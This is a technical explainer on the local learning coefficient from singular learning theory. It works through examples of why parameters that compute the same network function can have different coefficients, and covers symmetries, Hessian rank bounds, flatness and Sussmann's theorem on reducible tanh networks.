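# Functionally identical network parameters with different local learning coefficients

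## What is the local learning coefficient, and when do two parameters compute the same function?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) roughly measures how much freedom a model's parameters have to move around a particular setting before the model's predictions get worse. A lower LLC means more freedom. The idea comes from singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameters can give the same predictions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the local version as a measure of how complex a trained network is.

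Two networks with the same architecture can give the same output on every input and still have different LLCs. This is odd for a measure of complexity, since no test of the networks' behaviour could distinguish them. It happens because the LLC depends on the loss in a neighbourhood of a parameter, and the loss can change in very different ways around two parameters that compute the same function.

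### Excess loss and fibres

A parametric model is a family of probability distributions p(y | x, w), one for each vector w of d real numbers. In a neural network, w lists all the weights and biases. The data come from a true distribution: inputs x follow q(x), and outputs follow q(y | x). The excess loss K(w) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model at w, that is, the average over the data of

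log q(y | x) − log p(y | x, w).

K is never negative, and it is zero exactly where the model is right. Suppose a network f(x, w) predicts a number, the noise around the prediction is Gaussian with variance 1, and the truth is the same network at some parameter w₀. Then K is half the mean squared difference between the two outputs:

K(w) = ½ E[(f(x, w) − f(x, w₀))²], with the average over inputs from q(x).

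With real data, usually no parameter reproduces the truth exactly, so the theory measures the loss relative to its value at a local minimum. But the exact case is simpler for comparing parameters that compute the same function.

The fibre of a function is the set of all parameters of one architecture that compute it. For example, a network with one hidden unit and no biases computes f(x) = a·tanh(bx). The fibre of 2·tanh(3x) consists of two points, (a, b) = (2, 3) and (−2, −3). The fibre of the zero function contains every point with a = 0 or b = 0, so it is a pair of crossing lines.

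### The volume law

Pick a parameter w* with K(w*) = 0 and draw a small ball around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where K is below ε. As ε goes to 0 this volume shrinks, and Watanabe proved that for analytic K (K with a convergent power series around each point) it always shrinks in the same form:

V(ε) ~ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC at w*, and the whole number m is the multiplicity. Once the ball is small enough, its size affects the constant c but not λ or m. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby parameters are almost as good as w* even at a strict tolerance. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as about the number of extra bits needed to specify the set of good parameters when an already small tolerance is halved. If two points have the same λ, the one with the larger m has more volume around it.

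Watanabe's original quantity, the learning coefficient, is the smallest LLC over all parameters that fit the true distribution. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, stress that the LLC and the learning coefficient are different. The LLC at a randomly chosen perfect fit may be higher than the learning coefficient.

λ can be read as half a number of parameters. A regular model has a single best parameter and a loss that curves upwards in every direction around it, so K is approximately quadratic there. The region where K < ε is then an ellipsoid with a radius of order √ε, and in d dimensions its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. In other models, 2λ replaces d in results such as the free energy formula behind the Bayesian information criterion. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani, 2026)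 therefore describes λ as half the model's "effective number of parameters". This number need not be whole, and Furman and Lau call λ a kind of fractional dimension.

### Four losses worked by hand

In the next examples x and y stand for two parameters, not for inputs and outputs, and each lies between −1 and 1.

If K = x² + y², the region K < ε is a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1, as in any regular model with two parameters.

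If K = x², the parameter y has no effect on K. The region is a strip of half-width √ε and area 4√ε, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

If K = x⁴, the strip has half-width ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. The parameter x affects the model so weakly near zero that it counts as half a parameter.

The case K = x²y² is more interesting. The region |xy| < √ε is a cross that hugs both axes, and its area is

4√ε + 2√ε · log(1/ε).

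The second term dominates for small ε, so at the origin λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At a point on an axis away from the origin, say (1/2, 0), x stays close to 1/2 in a small ball, so K is y² times a factor that stays between two positive constants. Lin (2010) proves in general, in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, that such factors change neither λ nor m, so this point has λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The higher multiplicity at the origin gives the cross a larger area than the strip for K = x², by a factor of 5.6 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 10.2 at ε = 10⁻⁸. This ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks, but more slowly than any power of 1/ε, so it does not affect λ.

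The tanh network above produces this last loss when the true function is zero, because a·tanh(bx) is close to abx for small b. Every point on the two lines computes the zero function and has λ = 1/2, but the crossing point has a higher multiplicity.

For any product of powers of the parameters, Lin gives a rule: λ at the origin is the smallest of the reciprocals of the exponents, and m is the number of parameters that attain this minimum. With x⁴y², for example, λ = 1/4 and m = 1. A tiny network with exactly this loss appears in Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*. It has one hidden unit with a squaring activation, so its output on input x is b(ax)², and its excess loss for the zero function is proportional to a⁴b². Compare two of its parameters:

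- At (a, b) = (1, 0) the loss behaves like b², so λ = 1/2.
- At (a, b) = (0, 1) it behaves like a⁴, so λ = 1/4.

Both networks output zero on every input. A small change δ in b changes the first network's output by δx², while the same change in a changes the second network's output by δ²x², which is far smaller.

Losses are rarely given in product form, but a theorem of Hironaka's guarantees that some change of coordinates, possibly one that collapses parts of the space, puts an analytic K into that form. Finding that change is hard. For polynomials in two parameters, *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) provides an algorithm that always terminates with the exact value of λ. Researchers estimate λ by sampling for large networks and rely on bounds in many of the remaining cases.

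### Two working rules

The first rule is that λ adds over independent groups of parameters. If K = K₁ + K₂, where K₁ and K₂ have no parameter in common, then

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1.

This is because K₁ + K₂ is below ε wherever K₁ and K₂ are both below ε/2, and both are below ε wherever their sum is. So V(ε) lies between V₁(ε/2)·V₂(ε/2) and V₁(ε)·V₂(ε), and the exponents add when powers are multiplied.

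For example, K = (x + y)² + y⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The two terms share no variables in the coordinates u = x + y and y, and a smooth invertible change of coordinates does not alter λ. Lin uses this function to warn against dropping y⁴ as negligible beside the square, which would give 1/2. The coefficients can be added only when the terms share no variables. K = x² + x²y² has λ = 1/2, because for small y it is within a constant factor of x². Adding the coefficients of its two terms, which both contain x, would incorrectly give 1.

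The second rule bounds λ with plain linear algebra. The Jacobian rank r at a parameter is the number of independent first-order changes in the function that small changes of the parameter can produce. For a network, it is the number of linearly independent functions among the derivatives ∂f/∂w₁, …, ∂f/∂w_d, with independence judged on the inputs that the data contain. At a parameter with K = 0 and d parameters in all,

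r/2 ≤ λ ≤ (d + r)/4.

To see why, look at the second-order part of K. With Gaussian noise, a small step h in parameter space raises K by about half the mean square of the first-order change in the output. So the Hessian of K, the matrix of its second derivatives, is flat in exactly those directions that leave the function unchanged to first order, and its rank is r. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) then uses a standard lemma to find coordinates in which

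K = u₁² + … + u_r² + h(v),

where v collects the other d − r coordinates and the remainder h is never negative and has no quadratic part. By the addition rule λ = r/2 + λ(h), and since λ(h) cannot be negative, the lower bound follows. For the upper bound, note that a function which is never negative cannot start with a cubic term, so h is at most of fourth order. It stays below ε at least in a ball of radius proportional to ε^(1/4), whose volume is proportional to ε^((d−r)/4). Hence λ(h) is at most (d − r)/4, and r/2 + (d − r)/4 = (d + r)/4.

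Lin proved the upper bound in 2010, in the language of ideals and for the quantity 2λ. A 2024 forum post, *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, presented it as new after its author had failed to find it in the literature. The post first had a 3 in the denominator, which a reader improved to the 4.

The examples so far, all with d = 2, fall at both ends of the range and in between:

| Excess loss and point | r | Lower bound r/2 | λ | Upper bound (d + r)/4 | m |
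|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² at the origin | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x² at the origin | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| (x + y)² + y⁴ at the origin | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| x⁴ at the origin | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x²y² at the origin | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| x²y² at (1/2, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |

The bounds are (d − r)/4 apart, so they are more useful when the rank r is close to the number of parameters d. With 1,000 parameters, λ is between 495 and 497.5 if the rank is 990, but anywhere between 100 and 300 if the rank is 200. Graziani narrows the range somewhat by excluding from d the directions in which a continuous symmetry of the architecture moves the parameters, since K does not change along them.

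### When λ is exactly half the rank

The lower bound is exact if and only if the remainder h is zero throughout a neighbourhood of the point. This means that the set where K = 0 is a smooth surface of dimension d − r near the point. The parameter can then move in any direction that is free to first order, possibly along a curve, without changing the loss. The multiplicity is then 1.

If the Jacobian rank r is constant in a neighbourhood of the parameter, then λ = r/2. Graziani's main argument relies on this condition, under which suitable coordinates turn the map from parameters to functions into a linear projection. The condition is not necessary. A model with the two outputs x and xy has rank 1 where x = 0 and rank 2 elsewhere, but its loss near the origin is again x² + x²y² up to a constant, with λ = 1/2 = r/2 at the origin.

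*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies a small network where this counting works. The network represents six features in two dimensions, with two weights and one bias per feature, for 18 parameters in all. At one critical point of the loss, the six weight vectors form a hexagon. Rotating the hexagon does not change the network's output, which leaves 17 directions that matter, and the LLC is 8.5. At another, only five vectors are in use, and they form a pentagon. The sixth feature's two weights and bias are also free, and the LLC is 7.

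Counting directions fails when a direction has no first-order effect on the prediction but does have a higher-order one. Kurumadani (2024) gives an example in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*. The data are the number of heads in two tosses of a fair coin, and the model is a mixture of two coins whose three parameters are the two biases and the mixing weight. When both coins are fair, the mixing weight has no effect, and the two biases change the prediction in the same way to first order. So r = 1 and d = 3, and the bounds place λ between 1/2 and 1. In suitable coordinates, the loss behaves like u² + 8v⁴ and does not depend on the third coordinate, so λ = 3/4. The v⁴ term comes from biasing the two coins in opposite directions, which leaves the average number of heads unchanged but makes two matching tosses slightly more likely.

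Suzuki and colleagues have a complete formula for one model, which shows how half the rank can be right at some parameters and too low at others. In their model the probability that a person answers a test item correctly depends on a(θ − b), where θ is the person's ability, b the difficulty of the item, and a how sharply the item separates strong from weak respondents. They prove that at every parameter that fits the truth

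λ = (r + S)/2,

where S is the number of items for which a = 0 and b equals an ability that all respondents share. Every such item adds 1/2 to λ that the rank misses. With one respondent, whose ability the model fixes at zero, an item of this sort contributes a loss of the form a²b², so the origin of the cross above is also a point in a working statistical model.

### Same function everywhere, or only on the data?

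K is an average over inputs drawn from q(x), so it does not depend on what a network does on inputs that never occur. Kurumadani (2024) states that K is zero exactly when the model's distribution equals the true one with probability 1 under the true distribution. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, defines a perfect fit as agreement for almost every data point. Both conditions are weaker than computing the same function on every input.

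For many networks, the two conditions are equivalent. Suppose the activation function is analytic, such as tanh, the logistic sigmoid or swish, and the input distribution q(x) has positive density throughout a small ball. Let w and w₀ be parameters that give the same outputs on the data, and let g(x) = f(x, w) − f(x, w₀).

1. Since the networks agree for almost every input, g is zero at almost every point of the ball. It is continuous, so it is zero at every point of the ball.
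2. Sums and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, so g is an analytic function of x on the whole input space.
3. An analytic function that vanishes on an open ball has only zero coefficients in its power series there, and by the identity theorem it vanishes everywhere.

So w and w₀ give the same output on every input, and the set where K = 0 is exactly the fibre. Any two parameters in this set therefore compute the same function, even if their LLCs differ.

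If the inputs do not fill a region, the argument fails even for tanh. For example, if the true function is a·tanh(bx) with a = b = 1 and the only inputs are −1 and 1, the parameters a ≈ 1.648, b = 0.5 also fit the data perfectly, since both networks output 0.762 at x = 1. But at x = 2 the true function gives 0.964 and the other network gives 1.255. The LLC also depends on the inputs. On these two inputs, the fit depends only on a·tanh(b), so the perfect fits form a curve and λ = 1/2. If the inputs fill an interval instead, the derivatives of the output in a and b are linearly independent functions, so r = d = 2, both bounds equal 1, and λ = 1, twice the earlier value for the same parameter and function. Lau and colleagues note that the exponent depends on the data distribution, so comparing two LLCs makes sense only when both use the same distribution.

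Real data often have this defect. If a border pixel is black in every image, changing the weights that lead from it doesn't change K, although it can affect the network's output on other images. Language models take sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so their inputs are isolated points, not an open region.

The activation can also allow two parameters to agree on the data but compute different functions. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so it can be zero on a whole interval without being zero everywhere. The network a·max(0, x − 5) outputs zero on all inputs between −1 and 1, whatever a is. If the data lie in that interval and the true function is zero, then K is zero for every a, the volume V(ε) does not shrink as ε decreases, and λ = 0. Yet at x = 6, the network outputs 0 when a = 0 and 7 when a = 7.

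## Why do permuting and rescaling hidden units leave the coefficient unchanged?

Swapping two hidden units, together with all their weights, gives a different parameter but the same output on every input. The swap maps a neighbourhood of the old parameter onto a neighbourhood of the new one without changing the loss at any point, so the low-loss volumes around the two shrink at the same rate and the LLC stays the same. Rescaling a ReLU unit also stretches or squeezes the neighbourhood, but this changes the volumes only by a bounded factor, which doesn't affect the LLC.

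### The invariance theorem

Let w be a parameter with K(w) = 0, and let T be a smooth map defined near w, with a smooth inverse. If K(T(w′)) = K(w′) for every w′ near w, then w and T(w) have the same λ and m.

Lau and colleagues prove this with the change-of-variables formula for integrals:

1. Take a small closed ball B around w, and let B′ be its image under T. Since T preserves K, it carries the part of B where K < ε exactly onto the part of B′ where K < ε. Call the volumes of these two parts V(ε) and V′(ε).
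2. By the change-of-variables formula, V′(ε) is the integral of |det DT(w′)| over the part of B where K < ε. Here DT is the matrix of first derivatives of T, and |det DT| is the factor by which T stretches volume near w′.
3. This factor is continuous, and it is never zero because T has a smooth inverse. On the closed ball it therefore lies between two positive constants c₁ and c₂, so c₁V(ε) ≤ V′(ε) ≤ c₂V(ε).
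4. B′ is usually not a ball, but it contains a small ball around T(w) and fits inside a larger one. The low-loss volumes in both balls follow the volume law with the λ and m of T(w), so V′(ε) shrinks at that rate too.
5. If w and T(w) had different values of λ or m, the ratio V′(ε)/V(ε) would go to zero or infinity as ε goes to 0. Step 3 rules this out.

The inverse of T has to be smooth as well. For example, if K = u² for a single parameter u, the substitution u = s³ is smooth and invertible, but its inverse, the cube root, has no derivative at zero. In terms of s, K is s⁶, and λ falls from 1/2 to 1/6.

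In Bayesian statistics, V(ε) weights each parameter by its prior density. If the density is positive and continuous at both points, it lies between two positive constants near each of them, so the same argument applies. The prior doesn't have to be symmetric under T, but it does have to be positive at both points, because a zero there can change λ. For example, with K = x² and a prior density proportional to |x|, the weighted volume is proportional to ε instead of √ε, so λ is 1 instead of 1/2.

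### Exact symmetries of common networks

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the maps on parameter space that leave a network's output unchanged for every parameter and every input. The table lists the most common ones and the factor by which each multiplies volume.

| Where it applies | Change to the weights | Why the output stays the same | Volume factor |
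|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer with one activation function throughout | Reorder the units, with their incoming and outgoing weights | The next layer adds up the units' contributions in any order | 1 |
| tanh unit | Reverse the sign of all incoming and outgoing weights | tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) | 1 |
| ReLU unit with p incoming weights (bias included) and q outgoing ones | Multiply the incoming weights by α > 0 and divide the outgoing ones by α | max(0, αz) = α·max(0, z) | α^(p−q) |
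| Two linear layers W₂W₁ without biases, from n inputs to k outputs | Replace W₁ by gW₁ and W₂ by W₂g⁻¹, for any invertible matrix g | g⁻¹g is the identity | \|det g\|^(n−k) |
| Query and key matrices of an attention head | Replace W_Q by W_Q g⁻¹ and W_K by W_K gᵀ | The attention scores depend only on W_Q W_Kᵀ | 1 |
| Softmax output layer | Add one vector to the weights of every class | Softmax ignores a shift common to all classes | 1 |

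*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives a one-line proof that permuting hidden units leaves the network's output unchanged. If σ acts on each unit separately and P is a permutation matrix, then σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). Replacing W₁ by PW₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ therefore gives the output W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x), since PᵀP is the identity.

The softmax shift is a translation and the other maps are linear, so all of them are smooth even where the activation is not. The theorem's proof also doesn't require K to have any special form, so if the volume law holds at some parameter of a ReLU network, it holds with the same λ and m at every rescaled copy. A deeper network has the symmetries of each pair of adjacent layers.

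A tanh network with ten hidden units has 10! orderings of those units and 2¹⁰ choices of sign, so a typical parameter has about 3.7 billion copies, counting itself, all with the same LLC.

The theorem shows that these copies are equally degenerate, but it doesn't give the value of λ. A continuous symmetry puts an upper bound on λ because it reduces the number of coordinates that K depends on. Consider a ReLU network with three inputs, ten hidden units with biases, and one output without a bias. It has 50 parameters, and each hidden unit can be rescaled independently. If no unit has all its weights at zero, K depends on only 40 coordinates near a perfect fit, so λ is at most half that number, 20. Graziani proves for polynomial networks that λ equals the corresponding upper bound wherever the Jacobian rank is as large as the symmetries allow, and is lower at other parameters where the symmetries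 still act freely. Permutations and sign flips give no upper bound because they only move parameters between separate points.

The theorem also covers some maps that change the function, because its condition concerns only K. One example is adding a constant to a weight from a pixel that is black in every image. Zhao and colleagues use the term distribution symmetry for maps that preserve only the average loss over the data.

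### Curvature changes under rescaling

A ReLU unit with incoming weight u > 0 and outgoing weight v computes v·max(0, ux), which equals uv·max(0, x). Let the true function be max(0, x), and choose the scale of the inputs so that the mean square of max(0, x) is 1. Then

K = ½(uv − 1)².

Rescaling with α = 10 moves the parameter from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), and both points fit perfectly. At any point where uv = 1, the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and u² + v². The nonzero eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), so the loss is about 50 times as curved at the second point.

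λ is 1/2 at both. One way to see this is with a more general theorem by Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. Their version allows a map to a space with fewer dimensions, provided that K depends only on the new coordinates and the map's Jacobian has full rank at the point. Here K depends only on the product uv, whose gradient (v, u) is not zero. So λ is the same as for the one-parameter loss ½(p − 1)² at p = 1, which is 1/2.

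The volumes differ between the two points. Near each point, the region K < ε is a thin strip along the curve uv = 1. Its width is 2√ε at (1, 1) and about 0.28√ε at (10, 0.1), so a small disc around the first point contains about seven times as much low-loss area as an equal disc around the second. The ratio stays near seven as ε shrinks, and a constant factor does not change the exponent. Lau and colleagues stress that invariance holds only in the limit as ε goes to zero, not for V(ε) at a fixed tolerance. They also tested their estimator separately under ReLU rescaling, since estimates of λ from finite samples need not be exactly invariant.

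A prior can make the difference far larger. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the density at (10, 0.1) is about 2 × 10²¹ times lower than at (1, 1). This adds 49 to the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the prior-weighted likelihood summed over a neighbourhood. A difference of 1/2 in λ adds ½ log n for n data points, and n would have to be about 4 × 10⁴² for this term to reach 49. So two parameters with equal λ can have very different posterior probabilities at any realistic sample size.

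### The 2017 objection to flatness

Many researchers have suspected that networks perform well on new data when training ends in a flat minimum, where the loss rises slowly in every direction. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling can make the same function look flat or sharp. Rescaling by α divides the Hessian's block for the incoming weights by α² and multiplies the block for the outgoing weights by α². They prove that if the Hessian is nonzero at a minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, its largest eigenvalue can be made arbitrarily large by choosing α. Rescaling doesn't change the function, so the network performs equally well on new data.

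They also considered the volume of the whole connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within ε of its lowest value. This volume is infinite at every minimum where neither weight matrix is zero, so it can't be used to compare those minima. In the example above, the low-loss strip between u = 1 and u = M has area 2√(2ε)·log M, which grows without limit as M increases. The LLC avoids this problem by measuring volume only in a small ball.

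The rank of the Hessian H does not change, because at a minimum a smooth change of coordinates turns H into AᵀHA for some invertible matrix A. The rank bounds on λ are therefore the same at all symmetric copies of a parameter. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove the lower bound, λ ≥ rank(H)/2, at every local minimum of an analytic loss, including minima that do not fit the truth perfectly.

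This invariance makes the coefficient a coarser measure. K = x² and K = 100x² both have λ = 1/2, although the second loss is far more sensitive to x. Lau and colleagues note that some researchers therefore use the logarithm of the volume law's constant c as a complexity measure. For a regular model, c comes from the determinant of the Hessian. In a ReLU network, that determinant is zero at every minimum with an active unit, because the loss is flat along the rescaling direction.

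Others have tried to correct flatness measures for various kinds of dependence on coordinates, and *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) cites a series of such measures from 2020 to 2022. A more thorough approach is to measure curvature on the quotient, the space in which all symmetric copies of a parameter count as one point. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) did this for transformers, where earlier work had found only a weak correlation between flatness and generalisation. They attribute this to the larger symmetries of attention, and report that sharpness on the quotient does correlate with generalisation.

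Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, proves that if stochastic gradient descent with batch size B and learning rate η is stable near a perfect fit to the training data, the trace of the quotient Hessian is at most 2B/η. A small trace limits how sharply the output changes with the input, which bounds the error on new data if the training examples cover the input distribution well enough. In a test on a ReLU network with ten hidden units and 25 training examples, all 11 stable combinations of B and η satisfied the bound on the trace. Because that bound is already proved, the conclusion about new data depends more on the coverage assumption than on this test.

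Quotient curvature still depends on how distance is measured on the quotient, while λ does not. It is also undefined at some of the parameters where the LLC is most informative. Miyagawa excludes any parameter that a symmetry leaves fixed, such as one with two identical units, which can be swapped without changing the parameter. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) goes further by requiring that symmetries account for every direction that leaves the outputs unchanged to first order. This excludes any parameter where two units have equal incoming weights, because outgoing weight can shift from one unit to the other without affecting the output.

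### The map must preserve the loss nearby

A map can preserve the function at every point of a fibre and still change λ. The network with output b(ax)² again provides an example. Its excess loss for the zero function is proportional to a⁴b², so the fibre consists of the two lines a = 0 and b = 0. Exchanging the values of a and b is smooth and invertible, and it maps the fibre onto itself, so every network on the fibre still outputs zero. But it takes (1, 0), where λ = 1/2, to (0, 1), where λ = 1/4. The theorem does not apply because the exchange changes the loss at points near the fibre. For example, it takes (1, 0.1) to (0.1, 1), which reduces a⁴b² from 0.01 to 0.0001.

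The word "symmetry" can hide this distinction. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, apply it to sign flips and rescaling, but also to changes that work only when a network has redundant units. Consider the output a₁·tanh(b₁x) + a₂·tanh(b₂x). Moving an amount δ from a₂ to a₁ changes it by

δ·(tanh(b₁x) − tanh(b₂x)),

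which is zero for every x only if b₁ = b₂. So the move preserves the function when the incoming weights are equal, but not at nearby parameters where they differ slightly. λ may still be the same before and after, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

If two parameters have different values of λ, no symmetry connects them. Muta and Imaizumi give formulas for linear networks in which a product UV has to equal a fixed matrix. Suppose U is 3 × 2, V is 2 × 4, and the target has a 1 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. A solution with U of rank 2 and V of rank 1 has λ = 9/2, while one with U of rank 1 and V of rank 2 has λ = 4. A change of basis between the layers keeps the rank of each factor, so it cannot turn one solution into the other. Two parameters with the same λ may also have no symmetry connecting them, since a third solution, with both factors of rank 1, also has λ = 4.

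## Which parameters compute the same function without being related by a symmetry?

When a tanh network with one hidden layer computes a function that no smaller network could, any two parameters for that function differ only by a permutation of the hidden units and some sign flips, so they have the same LLC. If a smaller network could compute the function, some hidden units are spare, and the fibre contains whole lines or surfaces of parameters. Many of these parameters are not related by any symmetry, so their LLCs may differ.

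### A network with one unit too many

Take a network with two hidden units and no biases, whose output is a₁·tanh(b₁x) + a₂·tanh(b₂x). One unit is enough to compute 2·tanh(3x), so the other is spare. Here are two ways to use the pair, with each unit written as (outgoing weight, incoming weight):

- Duplicated pair: units (1, 3) and (1, 3) give tanh(3x) + tanh(3x).
- Zero outgoing weight: units (2, 3) and (0, 5) give 2·tanh(3x) + 0·tanh(5x).

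Swapping the units or flipping their signs can reorder the absolute values of the outgoing weights but cannot change them. These values are 1 and 1 for the duplicated pair, and 2 and 0 for the other parameter, so no permutation or sign flip turns one into the other. The Jacobian has rank 2 at the duplicated pair and rank 3 at the other parameter, so no smooth change of coordinates can take one point to the other and preserve the function nearby.

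Yet two straight-line moves join them without changing the output. The first shifts outgoing weight between the duplicates until they are (2, 3) and (0, 3). The next raises the second unit's incoming weight from 3 to 5, which has no effect because the unit's output is multiplied by zero.

The fibre of 2·tanh(3x) consists of twelve lines. The table gives one line of each kind, where t can be any number. Permutations and sign flips produce the rest.

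| Spare unit | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Lines of this kind | Jacobian rank at most points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero outgoing weight | (2, 3) | (0, t) | 4 | 3 |
| Zero incoming weight | (2, 3) | (t, 0) | 4 | 3 |
| Duplicate | (t, 3) | (2 − t, 3) | 4 | 2 |

### Sussmann's theorem

Now let the network have h hidden units with biases, and the output

a₀ + a₁·tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + a_h·tanh(b_h x + c_h).

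A parameter is reducible if a network with fewer hidden units could compute its function. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that this happens exactly when at least one of the following holds:

- a_i = 0 for some unit. The unit has no effect on the output, so it can go.
- b_i = 0 for some unit. The unit outputs the constant tanh(c_i), which the output bias a₀ can absorb.
- (b_i, c_i) = (b_j, c_j) for two units. One unit can do the work of both, with outgoing weight a_i + a_j.
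- (b_i, c_i) = (−b_j, −c_j) for two units. Because tanh is odd, unit j can do the work of both with outgoing weight a_j − a_i.

With several inputs or outputs, a_i and b_i are vectors, and any condition that a vector is zero or matches another must hold for every entry. Sussmann's proof covers several inputs but only one output. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) extends it to several outputs.

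Sussmann also proved that two irreducible parameters compute the same function only if permutations and sign flips turn one into the other. The fibre of an irreducible parameter with h hidden units therefore has exactly 2^h·h! points, or 48 when h = 3. These points are distinct because no unit has zero weights and no two units are equal up to sign.

Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, explain the one-layer case with complex numbers. If x can be complex, tanh(bx + c) becomes infinite at certain points, called poles. They lie on the vertical line with real part −c/b, and the ones nearest the real axis are at a distance of π/(2|b|) from it. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows:

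1. Suppose two irreducible parameters compute the same function. Subtract one network from the other. The tanh terms of both then add up to a constant, which has no poles.
2. Among the terms whose poles share a vertical line, pick one with the largest |b|. Terms with a smaller |b| have no pole as close to the real axis, so only a term with the same |b| can cancel this one's nearest pole.
3. If two terms have the same |b| and the same −c/b, their (b, c) are equal up to sign. An irreducible parameter never has two such units, so the matching unit must be in the other network. Its outgoing weight must match too, up to the same sign, or the pole would remain.
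4. Remove the matched pair and repeat until no terms are left.

The derivatives of the output with respect to b_i and c_i have double poles, and a similar argument shows that all 3h + 1 derivatives are linearly independent at an irreducible parameter. So if the inputs fill an interval, the Jacobian rank equals the number of parameters and λ = (3h + 1)/2 at every irreducible parameter. The rank is lower at a reducible parameter. For example, when a_i = 0, small changes in b_i and c_i have no first-order effect on the output.

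Permutations and sign flips are also the only symmetries of tanh networks. Chen and colleagues proved this in 1993 for analytic maps, in networks of any depth. With one hidden layer, it holds for every continuous map. A continuous map that preserves the network's function must send each irreducible parameter to one of its 2^h·h! equivalents, so it applies the same permutation and flips throughout a connected region of irreducible parameters. Neighbouring regions meet along walls given by a single equation, such as a₁ = 0. Two different combinations of permutation and flips agree only where at least two equations hold, so a continuous map can't switch between them at a wall.

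### The fibre of a reducible parameter

Reducible parameters have zero volume in parameter space, so a network with random continuous weights is irreducible with probability 1. But if the true function fits in a smaller network, every perfect fit is reducible. Farrugia-Roberts points out that training does not pick parameters at random, so sets of zero volume can still matter in practice. A trained network may be close to a reducible parameter without being reducible itself, and measuring how close is computationally intractable in general.

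Farrugia-Roberts describes these fibres starting from an algorithm that converts every parameter for a function to one standard form. It removes spare units one at a time, setting their weights to zero and adjusting the other units or the output bias to compensate. It then flips signs so that the remaining incoming weights are positive, and sorts the units. Two parameters compute the same function exactly when the algorithm gives the same result for both.

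Running the algorithm backwards yields the whole fibre as a union of simple pieces. On each piece, every hidden unit has one of three roles:

- Constant: its incoming weight is zero, and the output bias compensates for its constant output.
- Copy: it has the incoming weight and bias, up to sign, of a unit that the smallest network needs. The outgoing weights of all copies of that unit add up, with their signs, to the value needed.
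- Cancelling: it belongs to a group of units with the same incoming weight and bias up to sign, whose outgoing weights cancel. A group can consist of a single unit with outgoing weight zero.

The pieces of the fibre can have different dimensions. In a network with one input and one output, a constant unit has two free parameters, its outgoing weight and bias. A single unit with zero outgoing weight also has two, its incoming weight and bias. Each extra copy adds only one, its outgoing weight, and another copy's outgoing weight must change to compensate. If the network has ten hidden units and the function needs four, the fibre has pieces of dimension 12, where all six spare units are constant, and pieces of dimension 6, where all six are extra copies.

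Farrugia-Roberts notes that the kind of degeneracy at a reducible parameter depends on whether several pieces of the fibre meet there and on how quickly the function changes as the parameter moves away from the fibre.

A reducible fibre has many pieces, but it is always connected, and a path of straight segments joins any two of its points. Once the spare unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weight and bias can change to match those of a unit in use. The spare unit can then take over that unit's outgoing weight, which makes the other unit spare. Repeating these steps can swap two units or flip a sign without changing the output along the way. The fibre of an irreducible parameter consists of isolated points, so no path within it can make the same swap or flip.

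If the function needs at most half of the hidden units, Farrugia-Roberts proves that seven segments are always enough. The argument also works without biases, and the two-unit network above needs all seven to flip the sign of unit 1 when it starts and ends with unit 2 at (5, 0):

| Segment | Unit 1 at the end | Unit 2 at the end | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 3) | (5, 0) | |
| 1 | (2, 3) | (0, 0) | Outgoing weight of unit 2 |
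| 2 | (2, 3) | (0, 3) | Incoming weight of unit 2 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | (2, 3) | Both outgoing weights |
| 4 | (0, −3) | (2, 3) | Incoming weight of unit 1 |
| 5 | (−2, −3) | (0, 3) | Both outgoing weights |
| 6 | (−2, −3) | (0, 0) | Incoming weight of unit 2 |
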